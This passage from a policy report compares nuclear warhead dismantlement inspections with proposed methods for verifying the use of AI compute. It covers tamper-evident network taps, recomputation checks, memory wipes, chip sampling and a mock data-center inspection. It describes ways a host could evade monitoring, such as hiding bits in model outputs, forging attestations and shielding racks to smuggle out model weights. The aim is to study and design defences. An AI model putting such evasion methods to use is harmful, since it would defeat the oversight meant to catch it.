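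The inspectors tried to fill the gap with documents about the bomb's history, but a host can forge them. Several inspectors wanted to start tracking the weapon earlier. Cliff and colleagues suggest that inspectors could watch soldiers remove a warhead from its missile and seal it in a container on the spot. A host is less likely to keep a fake on a working missile.

Both sides also have to trust that an information barrier works. Britain and Norway designed theirs jointly, built one prototype each, and used simple commercial parts that inspectors could examine. But the detector inside always receives the full signal, and someone could steal or alter the data before the software filters it. The project left that weakness for later work. The participants also only pretended to check the rest of the equipment for tampering.

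In July 1989, Soviet officials let five American scientists measure a real warhead without a barrier aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. One of them was Thomas Cochran, who had worked on the private seismic project at Semipalatinsk. The Americans put a detector about 70 centimeters from the warhead's center, ran it for about 20 minutes and kept the full gamma-ray reading, which confirmed that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Most analysts think this gave away no sensitive design information. Cochran suggested that several readings from different distances might have done so, by showing how the warhead's parts were arranged.

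### An unhelpful host

In a third exercise, in December 2010, the partners returned to their natural roles, with Norway inspecting and Britain playing Torland in a low-security building on an AWE site. The planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little experience of inspections, and to respond to requests without volunteering help. This led to an argument, as the planners had expected.

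The UK–Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* describes the visit. The Norwegians asked for floor plans, GPS location readings and details of the bomb's container, but the hosts refused all of these because they considered them part of the site's security. The hosts let in four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes, citing safety rules for explosives and radiation, though they also found small groups easier to control. The teams had not agreed on what "the facility" meant. The hosts counted the whole building, so the 75 minutes included the time inspectors spent changing into protective clothing.

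The inspectors formally met their objectives but had little confidence in what they had learned. In particular, they could not work out how a host might smuggle material out of the building. The UK–Norway Initiative concluded that a cooperative host could raise inspectors' confidence.

The comparison with 2009 supports this only weakly. The countries had swapped roles, and the Norwegians saw one storage area in a day, while the British had followed an entire dismantlement. The later hosts were less friendly and gave less information, so the inspectors had two reasons for doubt. A missing floor plan makes cheating easier to hide, but an unfriendly host may still be honest. Since neither host cheated, nobody could find out whether the more confident inspectors of 2009 would have been better at detecting cheating.

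The 2010 teams also tried a way of checking equipment that the host supplies. The hosts offered several seals, and the inspectors randomly chose some to use on the container and others to take away and cut open. Suppose a host supplies ten seals, two of them rigged. The inspectors pick one to use and four to cut open, and they will recognize a rigged seal if they open it. The host succeeds only if the seal in use is rigged and the four opened seals are sound, which has a probability of 2/10 × 70/126, or about 11%. Rigging any other number of seals gives the host a lower chance.

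This calculation assumes that nobody can swap the seals after the inspectors choose them. In the exercise, both teams lost sight of the seals between selection and use. A real host could have swapped them then, which would have made the random choice worthless.

### Two allies fall out over equipment

The United States and Britain can rehearse with real nuclear material because a 1958 agreement lets them share weapon secrets. If a method accidentally reveals something, it reveals it to an ally who may legally see it. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* describes four such exercises between 2002 and 2011. (The agency looks after American nuclear warheads.)

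Small choices by the hosts affected the visitors' trust. In 2002, American visitors went to Burghfield, where AWE assembles warheads. Minor issues turned into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. The hosts let selected staff talk to the visitors after a briefing, and nobody gave away a secret despite some searching questions. When the British visited Pantex, the American assembly plant in Texas, in 2006, the staff read out prepared answers. Scripted answers protect secrets better, but they made the visitors wonder at first whether the staff really worked there.

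The most ambitious exercise began in 2010, with the United States playing the monitoring state, Tachonia, and Britain playing the host, Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two teams spent 18 months negotiating an agreement and rules for the equipment. In November 2011, at Burghfield, the hosts dismantled a realistic mock-up of a warhead containing real nuclear material and simulated explosives.

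To avoid guarding an entire building, the teams set up a small enclosed area around the work, with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors at the exits. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) takes its title from this arrangement.

The equipment caused trouble because each side wanted to be the last to handle it. Inspectors need to authenticate a detector, which means making sure that it gives true readings and that nobody has altered it. The host needs to certify the same detector, which means making sure that it is safe and will not leak secrets. If the host opens the detector after the inspectors have approved it, the inspectors have to trust the host again, and the host has the same problem if the inspectors handle it last.

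The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell on the disagreement that followed between the monitors and the hosts. The monitors did not expect to have to justify their checks. The hosts wanted an equal part in the checks, because a mistake could lead the monitors to reject an honest dismantlement. The monitors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them, which made the hosts doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

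The two countries were close allies, the treaty was imaginary and no real warhead was at stake, yet they still lost confidence in each other. Hauck and Russell worked at the two countries' weapons laboratories, so they had little reason to exaggerate the quarrel. Rivals would probably find it harder to recover from such a quarrel. At a workshop in 2014, British and American experts discussed developing equipment together so that both sides could check it from the start. The two countries then began building a radiation monitor for doorways this way.

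### Chemical plants, test sites and larger groups

Some of the methods for managed access came from chemical arms control. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention held trial inspections at their own chemical plants and military sites. A challenge inspection under the convention can take inspectors into a building that has no chemical weapons but contains other secrets, so the negotiators had to find ways to protect those secrets. The planners of the 2002 visit to Burghfield drew on simulated challenge inspections like these.

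Norway's team in 2010 included former inspectors from the organization that enforces the convention, but their experience only partly prepared them. Participants noted that people from a non-nuclear state found it hard to inspect such an unfamiliar process, and thought inspectors would probably need several familiarization visits instead of one.

The CTBTO practices searching for signs of a secret nuclear explosion. Under the test-ban treaty, up to 40 inspectors could search as much as 1,000 square kilometers. The organization has held two full-scale field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014, and used the years between them to fix problems found in the first. These inspectors start with a suspicion and a large area to search, so their work is closer to looking for undeclared sites than to tracking a declared bomb.

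Other countries have since joined the nuclear exercises. In 2017, Norway and Britain rehearsed an inspection at a British air base with the United States and Sweden. In June of that year, members of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of more than 25 countries, spent a day talking through a dismantlement step by step. They concluded that inspectors from many countries should be able to monitor a dismantlement while protecting its secrets (Dunn, 2017, *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). However, the rules assumed that the host would comply "fully and cooperatively". The participants also decided that explosives in a sealed container were harder to detect than nuclear material, and asked whether a treaty needed to require a check for explosives.

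In 2022, another multilateral exercise, NuDiVe, had inspectors verify the dismantlement of a warhead belonging to the fictional state of Ipindovia. The organizers say the exercise took thousands of working hours.

Such costs are one reason Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security is developing virtual inspections to complement visits in person (Princeton SGS 2026). Working with ART+COM, a German design studio, the team has already captured storage containers and a mock warhead with a laser scanner. It plans a demonstration with international participants in 2028, funded by Longview Philanthropy. The researchers worry that governments will forget how to host inspectors now that New START has expired. Virtual visits could preserve some of that experience, but inspectors who see a site only through a scanner depend even more on knowing that nobody has tampered with the scanner.

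### The exercise with planted cheating

No one cheated in the British–Norwegian exercises, so the best evidence about deception comes from an American test in 1967, described in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The United States had offered to take uranium out of its weapons for peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. Officials wanted to know whether Soviet inspectors could confirm the removal without learning how American bombs worked.

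American military officers played the inspectors at four nuclear weapons plants. The organizers presented them with 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, and gave different teams different levels of access. Cliff and colleagues reproduce the results:

| What inspectors could do | Secrets exposed while inspecting the weapons | Correct calls on real or fake |
|---|---|---|
| Examine, weigh and measure the outside | 2 | 48% |
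| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 4 | 68% |
| Also take photographs and use more advanced radiation detectors | 6 | 75% |
| Also study X-rays of the weapons | 58 | 80% |

The teams with the least access were right less often than an inspector who called every weapon real, who would have been right 56% of the time. Looking through the access doors improved accuracy a great deal and exposed only two more secrets. The X-rays exposed another 52 and improved accuracy by just five percentage points. This suggests that a host can sometimes give inspectors much more confidence while revealing few extra secrets, although a simple count treats all secrets as equally valuable. The planners had designed one of the four types of fake to fool even the teams with X-rays, so nobody expected a perfect score.

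The organizers did not try to hide classified information, which raised the number of secrets exposed. From the first tour of the plants to the final laboratory tests, teams with the least access were exposed to 34 secrets and those with the most to 112. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (1967), which owned the plants, noted that tools and shipping containers revealed design details, and recommended a separate building used only for inspected dismantlement. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from a supposedly clean work area, and its analysis revealed classified information. The later British–Norwegian rule that inspectors change their clothes at the entrance guards against this kind of sampling.

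Inspectors did far worse in the laboratories, where they had to confirm the purity and type of the uranium and plutonium. The hosts controlled the equipment and deceived the inspectors by, for example, swapping samples or remotely adjusting an instrument to show 2% more uranium-235 than a sample contained. The inspectors caught seven of the 187 deceptions, or about 4%, most of them because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. The agency concluded that inspectors need complete control over the laboratory.

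Yet the agency also called 4% "a substantial risk for the evader". Cliff and colleagues support this by calculating that a host that cheats 20 times, with a 4% risk each time, has a 56% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.96^20). But the agency itself described the methods in the test as relatively unsophisticated, and a serious cheat would use more reliable equipment and train its staff better. If that cut the risk to 1% each time, the chance of getting caught at least once would fall to 18%.

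The agency thought the deceptions had become more effective as the test went on, because the last team, three professional scientists, caught none of the 12 it faced. This is weak evidence of a trend, since a team with an unchanged 4% detection rate would miss all 12 about 61% of the time. But the result suggests that expertise does not much help inspectors who have to use the host's instruments.

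None of these exercises has tested inspectors against a government that really meant to cheat. Even the 1967 hosts were Americans deceiving other Americans for research, and they had nothing to lose if they were caught. After the 2009 visit, the British and Norwegian teams identified several moments when the host could have diverted material or substituted a fake. They doubted that a host would take the risk, since nobody could have predicted these openings and they were unlikely to recur. But a government intent on cheating could plan an opening into the building before the inspectors arrived.

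## Engineering testbeds and red teams for AI verification hardware

In the 1967 test, inspectors who had to rely on the host's laboratory instruments caught only 4% of the deceptions. Two companies are now testing instruments for AI data centers on real chips. Lucid Computing, a startup registered in Delaware, is setting up a testbed in Europe where attackers will try to fool its equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that re-runs an AI model's work to check what a cluster did.

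Interest in this equipment grew over the summer of 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Three weeks later, *Time* magazine covered the engineers working on these tools (Perrigo, 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*).

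Most of the public information about these two projects comes from the companies themselves, and Lucid also has investors to satisfy. It has about fifteen staff and raised $13 million in November on the bet that regulators will start to demand proof of where AI models run (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet*).

### Lucid's testbed in Europe

The testbed is inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for users in its own country. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* does not name the institute. Lucid is fitting its equipment to two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs (the chips that do most of the work in AI), while the servers carry on with their normal jobs. Over 18 months, the project will test whether the equipment can check three claims:

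- Where the computing happens. A small controller starts up before the rest of the server, checks the built-in software of the server's components and gives the server a cryptographic identity. Auditors match that identity to a physical location.
- How the chips are used. The operator signs a list of jobs, called a manifest, and the equipment compares it with the server's power use and network traffic.
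- Which model is loaded. The server's processors produce an attestation of the software and model they are running.

Another computer in the cluster cross-checks all this evidence and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically linked to the one before, so a host that deleted one would leave a visible gap. The equipment never stores the full network traffic, and outsiders see the agreed facts but not the model or the users' data.

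Lucid builds the equipment and fixes its faults, but the institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid does not review the plan in advance. The attackers will try to tamper with the hardware, forge attestations, falsify power readings and smuggle data past the network controls. Before testing begins, the partners agree on how to publish the results, which will include any failures.

This separation matters because a company that writes its own test will mostly test for attacks it has already thought of. The British–Norwegian exercises included no cheating. Another possible advantage of the testbed is that the institute owns the building and runs the cluster, so the attackers it directs could have much the same access as a government cheating in its own data center.

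Lucid lists four targets for the project:

1. Estimates of computing work based on power use should be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
2. The equipment should detect an unauthorized change in a GPU's location.
3. It should detect network traffic above an approved limit.
4. Lucid should fix every vulnerability rated "high" or "critical" that the testing uncovers.

Only the first target sets a measurable level of performance. The second and third set no minimum success rate for the equipment and no limit on false alarms. Without that limit, an alarm that rang constantly would count as detecting every moved GPU. Lucid would meet the fourth target without doing anything if the attackers found nothing serious, so to interpret a good result, readers will need to know how skilled the attackers were and how long they spent. Lucid plans to publish the attack method, which should help.

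### From a network tap to a matched result

Amodo's recomputation pilot combines network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, with a matching method called DiFR, on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo gives few other details. However, Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows a single chatbot request through a system of this kind:

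1. A user's question enters the cluster through a cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable. A tap copies both, mixed in with all the other traffic.
2. The tap converts the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the host keeps the data.
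3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching data to a sealed computing environment inside its own facility.
4. Computers in that environment check the data against the hashes, then run the declared model on the same question.
5. If the new answer matches the old one, the computers check whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
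6. The inspectors learn the verdict and nothing else.

The host commits to its records in step 2, before it knows which ones the inspectors will ask for. In the 1967 laboratories, by contrast, the hosts could swap a sample after learning that inspectors wanted to test it.

Matching the answers in step 5 is hard because a re-run can give a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1 to 1,000 and then subtracts 1,000, it gets 0, because it rounds 1,001 to 1,000. If it subtracts 1,000 before adding 1, it gets 1. AI chips do huge numbers of such additions in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip and with how many requests it is handling.

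*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates this noise. A language model generates text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and then choosing one using a random number. The test gives a trusted copy of the model the random seed the host used, which is the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. The trusted copy should then choose the same token almost every time, except where two options were nearly tied. If the host had secretly used a different model, the tokens would differ more often.

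Inspectors don't need to re-run much of the work. If they check one request in every thousand, and the host handles 3,000 forbidden requests, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of sampling at least one. But this assumes that the check always identifies forbidden requests. If the host has found a way to make forbidden work pass, the inspectors could sample ten times as much and still find nothing. Designers can therefore learn more from attacks on step 5 than from attacks on the sampling.

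Amodo's account of the pilot gives no results.

### Recording everything that leaves

A tap is useful only if the host can't send messages past it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the University of Oxford's AI governance program published in April 2026, gives a detailed design to address this, with a device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. A host could still run a secret job inside the cluster, but it would struggle to get the results out.

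A sender can hide messages in network traffic, either in the numbers it can choose freely in each packet's header or in the gaps between packets. To counter this, the device overwrites those numbers with random ones and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Then it hashes the contents.

Whoever picks the random numbers could use them to send a message. So the host's machine and the inspectors' machine each pick a number and commit to it before receiving the other's. The device then combines the two, so neither side can control the outcome.

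The host also needs to know that the inspectors are getting only hashes. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, sends the host an exact copy of whatever the inspectors receive. The host can then recalculate the hashes and compare them with the copy.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Each token could in principle carry about 17 bits of hidden information. Checking answers against a re-run reduces this to about 0.1 bits, but not to zero, because the check has to tolerate some rounding noise. At that rate, by the paper's calculation, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could still leak about 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cheat controls every answer. The best remedy would be to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so that inspectors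 could reject any difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that does this for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed.

So far the design has only been simulated, and the simulation handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Other engineers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at full speed, which makes the gap less alarming. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also notes that the German stock exchange already uses fast programmable taps. The Oxford researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with one AI server, one gateway device and one server for checking. They also want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack it.

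### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

When American and British teams rehearsed a warhead dismantlement, they argued over the radiation detectors because each side wanted to be the last to handle them. Cankaya would avoid this by having each side bring its own computer. Both computers sit in the sealed environment, receive the same data and repeat the same work. Each side trusts only its own computer, and no verdict is released until their results match.

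The only components that both sides have to trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and the enclosure around the equipment. Inspectors could examine a splitter under a microscope. An advanced chip is much harder to check, since researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage one without adding parts or changing its layout. Cankaya notes that nuclear specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

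This is a serious problem for one part of Lucid's testbed. When a processor attests which model is loaded, the inspectors have to trust the company that made the processor. A European institute may be willing to trust Nvidia, but Chinese inspectors in Texas probably would not. Lucid responds that its layers of evidence overlap, so no single one has to be trusted completely. It also plans to develop recomputation prototypes for attackers to test in its partners' clusters. Still, if attestation survives the European red team, that will be weak evidence that a rival government would accept it.

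Cankaya's draft handles three kinds of failure differently. If the host cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work, or something may have broken. If the two trusted computers disagree with each other, nobody learns the verdict and an investigation begins.

The second kind could cause the most trouble. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest item in 10,000 failed to match, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms. Treating each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but if inspectors got used to dismissing them, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a malfunction. The draft calls for testing to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them, but it doesn't specify what an investigation would involve.

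The draft also sets a cost target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. It assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously. Cankaya offers the design as a proposal for experts to correct, and it has not yet been tested in a laboratory. Cankaya is also the lead author of the Oxford paper, so the similarities between the two designs are not independent support for either.

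### A measured result, and a list of gaps

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports measurements for one supporting technique. Inspectors might ask a host to erase everything in a cluster's memory, so that a secret job could not survive from one declared job to the next. To prove the erasure, the host has to fill the memory with numbers that its machines calculate from a seed sent by the inspectors. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow very little time for an answer. A host that had kept its secret data would not have room for all the numbers and could not recalculate the missing ones fast enough.

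Amodo first erased a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200s. From these tests, it estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of GB200s, a newer system, would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well would take more than 24 hours, because the disk in the test slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after writing about 12 gigabytes.

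If inspectors wiped a cluster once a month, 43 minutes would be 0.1% of the available time and 24 hours would be about 3%. A host would probably accept the first but might not accept the second. Amodo had to correct its first results because they left out part of the security requirement, which suggests that even routine-looking bench tests are worth publishing.

Amodo also grades the field's progress in a status report on recomputation. Lucid summarizes the grades. The algorithms have made significant progress, but four things are "not on track":

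- the security of the servers that do the re-running
- the reporting of results
- assurance that taps are properly installed
- physical security and audits

Red-teaming of recomputation has not started. These grades come from Amodo, which sells engineering in this area, and Lucid cites them to explain why its testbed is needed. But Amodo also gives an unfavorable grade to a system like its own pilot, rating it far from ready.

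David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reached a similar view in December. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. On this view, slow progress on the equipment would make an agreement more expensive but not impossible.

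### From 16 GPUs to 100,000

Lucid acknowledges that two servers are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000 chips. Some results from the testbed should still apply to larger clusters. If attackers can forge an attestation on one server, they can probably forge it on thousands of the same type. A successful defense is harder to extrapolate, because several problems barely show up at a small scale.

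Hidden messages in a model's answers are one example. At the Oxford paper's rates of 2,000 tokens per second per GPU and 0.1 bits per token, a 16-GPU testbed would leak 3,200 bits per second. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 79 years, but with 100,000 GPUs it would take less than five days. A red team that tried to steal a large model from the testbed would therefore fail, making the defense look excellent. If the team measured the leak per token instead, engineers could use the result to estimate the leak from a cluster of any size.

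Lucid's 10% target for power estimates has a similar weakness. An error of that size could hide the work of fewer than two GPUs in the testbed, but 10,000 in the large cluster. Meta trained Llama 3, its main 2024 model, on 16,384 H100s. As with the American estimates of Soviet tests, averaging across thousands of servers would remove most random errors but not a shared one. A host could look for a shared error by experimenting privately on its own servers.

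Accidental hardware failures also become more frequent in larger clusters. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours with Llama 3, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. At that rate, Lucid's 16 GPUs would have about four failures in 18 months, while 100,000 GPUs would have 48 a day. The testbed will therefore give inspectors almost no practice at telling ordinary failures from faked ones, unless the attackers stage failures.

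Another Lucid Computing proposal, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, is even harder to test on two servers. It would divide a data center into groups of machines and limit the traffic between them, which resembles Scher and Thiergart's idea of capping the data that flows in and out of groups of 128 chips. Lucid estimates that the limits would make secret training 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient, and calls the method "rapidly deployable today". The testbed's 16 GPUs would fill only an eighth of a 128-chip group, so attackers there could try to get around a traffic limit but could not find out how well a clever developer might train a model across hundreds of groups.

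Lucid considers installation the hardest part of scaling up. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers if each holds eight. One inspector who spent an hour checking the equipment on each server would need about six working years. A random sample of 300 servers would be much quicker to check, and if the host had tampered with 1% of the servers, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

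Sampling works badly when the host needs only one gap to cheat. If the host had tampered with just one of the 12,500 servers, the same sample would find it only 2.4% of the time. Missing that server may not matter much, since it contains only eight GPUs. But an unmonitored cable to the outside could carry the results of a secret job from the whole cluster, so inspectors would have to check every cable that leaves the building.

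## How a mock inspection of an AI data center would work

No mock inspection of an AI data center is on record as of December 2026. The closest thing is a proposal in Belfield (2025), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which lists "trial data centre audits and inspections" as a late step toward an international AI agency, after governments have agreed on safety standards and tried less intrusive monitoring. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

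Inspectors already visit data centers, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and smugglers get around the restrictions. Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, check whether chips are where the buyer said they would be. Nvidia does similar checks at its customers' sites. Inspectors under a treaty would also want to know what the chips are doing, and the host would have much more to hide.

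### The visit, step by step

Suppose the United States has declared a data center in Texas with 100,000 chips, and Chinese inspectors are coming to check it. In a rehearsal, Americans could play both the hosts and the inspectors, and the planners could plant some fake servers for the inspectors to find. The procedure below starts from the export inspections that Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and adds protections like those in the warhead exercises.

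| Step | What inspectors learn | What the host fears losing | How the host protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | Number and type of chips, their positions and their declared uses | Customers' names, expansion plans | Code numbers instead of names |
| 2. Access plan | What they may see, touch and measure | Secrets that several harmless answers reveal together | Seeing every request before granting any |
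| 3. Briefing | How the site works and what has changed since the declaration | Guard routines, careless remarks by staff | Trained spokespeople, fixed routes |
| 4. Perimeter and power check | Whether the building, cooling and electricity fit the declared chips | Weak points that a saboteur could use | Agreed meters, no inspectors' cameras |
| 5. Counting and identifying chips | Whether sampled chips are real and on the list | Network and cooling design | Covers over everything except the chip's label and test connection |
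| 6. Reading logs | Whether declared jobs account for the chips' time | Weights, training methods, customer data | Software that reveals only totals or a verdict |
| 7. Sealing | Whether anyone has opened or moved equipment since the last visit | Freedom to make repairs | Seals that staff can break if they record the reason |
| 8. Resolving an anomaly | Whether a mismatch has an innocent cause | Secrets it must reveal to clear itself | Extra access in small, agreed stages |
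| 9. Joint report | What both sides accept, and what they dispute | Publication of the site's weaknesses | Review for secrets before release |

Avellar and Grunewald want the company to supply paperwork in advance, including an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the inspectors' escorts. Without an inventory, inspectors can't tell a stray chip from a legitimate one, although they might still notice that a building is too small for the chips that should be in it. The Norwegian inspectors in 2010 had no floor plan and little confidence in their findings, so a host should probably expect to hand over a map of numbered rack positions, though it doesn't have to show what each rack is for.

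The access plan can vary from site to site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that more sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The plan also has to settle practical questions, such as who holds the instruments, because these caused much of the trouble between Britain and Norway.

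Chemical weapons inspectors tour a site before writing a detailed inspection plan, according to Wasil and colleagues. The same order would suit a data center, because the host has less time to prepare the racks if inspectors choose which ones to inspect after the tour.

The perimeter and power check can catch only large discrepancies. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The site should then use about 140 megawatts at full load, and a steady 170 megawatts would suggest roughly 21,000 extra chips. But 1,000 extra chips would increase power use by only 1%, and the additional cooling needed on a hot afternoon might increase it by as much.

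Electricity use is also weak evidence of what the chips are doing. A climate simulation can look like AI training on a power meter, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Software that also used data on network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

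Someone may already have found a way to cheat an inspection that counts chips. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. If the charges are true, the case is better evidence about deception than the warhead exercises, because the people being inspected had a real crime to hide.

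Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to compare the escorts' credentials with those the company sent in advance, make sure the equipment works, and check the stickers for signs of tampering. For stronger proof that a chip is real, inspectors can have it sign a message with its cryptographic key, which a dummy could not do.

Logs are closer to the host's most valuable secrets, but inspectors may not need to read much of them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the host keeps a register of its chips' activities, and inspectors check that the unaccounted-for hours are too few for a forbidden job. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours. If declared jobs account for 70 million, the other 2 million equal about 2,800 chips running all month. Whether that is enough for a forbidden job depends on the treaty's limits.

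The host could falsify the register. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak against an adversary. Inspectors would therefore want to compare the register with electricity records and re-run some of the jobs on trusted machines.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI system could screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell the inspectors only what bears on compliance. The two sides could erase the AI system afterward, whereas human inspectors would remember what they read. But the inspectors would need to know that the system had received all the relevant files and that nobody had manipulated it. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes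 combining attestations from a data center's chips with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. An operator could then prove the general design of a model without revealing its weights. The component technologies exist, but there are no common standards for combining them.

Seals will break often in a working data center because staff have to open servers to repair them. At an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45% of the AI chips each year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, or more than one a day, and other repairs would open more servers. If every broken seal counted as a suspected violation, the inspectors could not keep up. They could use a camera and a repair log to explain most of the broken seals, as long as they sometimes asked to see the removed parts.

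Suppose a serial number doesn't match the inventory. The inspectors could seal the rack and ask for the repair record. If the record doesn't explain the mismatch, they could have the chip sign a message to prove its identity, and then check more chips nearby. Each stage gives the inspectors a little more access, and the host can stop granting more once it has cleared itself. The access plan should set a deadline for each stage, because a cheating host could otherwise pretend to look for the paperwork for days while its staff removed evidence.

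In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the final report would list the chips checked, any discrepancies, and the explanations or corrections offered. Inspectors would also take photographs tagged with the time and place. These photographs could reveal the layout of a sensitive site, so the host could take them instead, with both sides keeping sealed copies. The host should be able to remove secrets from the report but not findings, and the inspectors should be able to record that the host withheld something.

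### What 300 chips can show

Checking all 100,000 chips would take too long, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose 1% of the chips, or 1,000, are misdeclared, meaning the chip in the rack is not the one on the list. A sample of 300 would include at least one misdeclared chip with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

If each check took 15 minutes, a sample of 300 chips would take 75 hours, or about two days for five teams. The same sample size would work about as well at a site with a million chips, because the chance of finding a misdeclared chip depends mainly on the percentage that are misdeclared.

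Inspectors could save time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, for a total of 304, but they would be much less likely to detect cheating than if they sampled slightly fewer chips individually from across the site. A cheating host would probably replace whole servers, as in the Super Micro case. If the 1,000 misdeclared chips filled 125 of the site's 12,500 servers, a sample of 38 servers would include at least one of those 125 only about 32% of the time.

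The 95% figure also assumes that inspectors recognize a misdeclared chip when they see one. If good replicas fooled them half the time, their chance of catching at least one would fall to 78%, and if the replicas fooled them nine times out of ten, it would fall to 26%. A mock inspection could measure directly how often replicas fool inspectors by hiding some among real servers.

The calculation fails if the host controls which racks the inspectors sample. A host could put all 1,000 misdeclared chips in a few racks and close those racks to inspectors, citing a customer's privacy. The inspectors would then have no chance of finding one, whether they checked 300 chips or 30,000. The right to refuse access to just 1% of the racks could be enough to hide all the misdeclared chips.

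If the host refused access to a rack, the access plan could count that as a failed check unless the host offered another way to verify the rack. Baker and colleagues note that states can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Inspectors also need to reach the racks soon after choosing them. If they announced their choice in the evening and started work the next morning, the host could swap servers overnight.

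Sampling chips at a declared data center cannot reveal chips kept elsewhere. If the host secretly bought 1,000 chips and put them in a warehouse across town, every chip in the declared data center could still match the list, and the inspectors would be right to pass the site. They would have a chance of detecting the hidden chips only if the host had taken them from the declared site, because the host would then have to leave a gap or put something in their place.

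Honest mistakes can also produce mismatches. If clerical errors affected 0.3% of an honest host's records, a sample of 300 would turn up at least one mismatch about 59% of the time. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and the inspectors would learn more from how well the host could explain it.

### Checking from a distance

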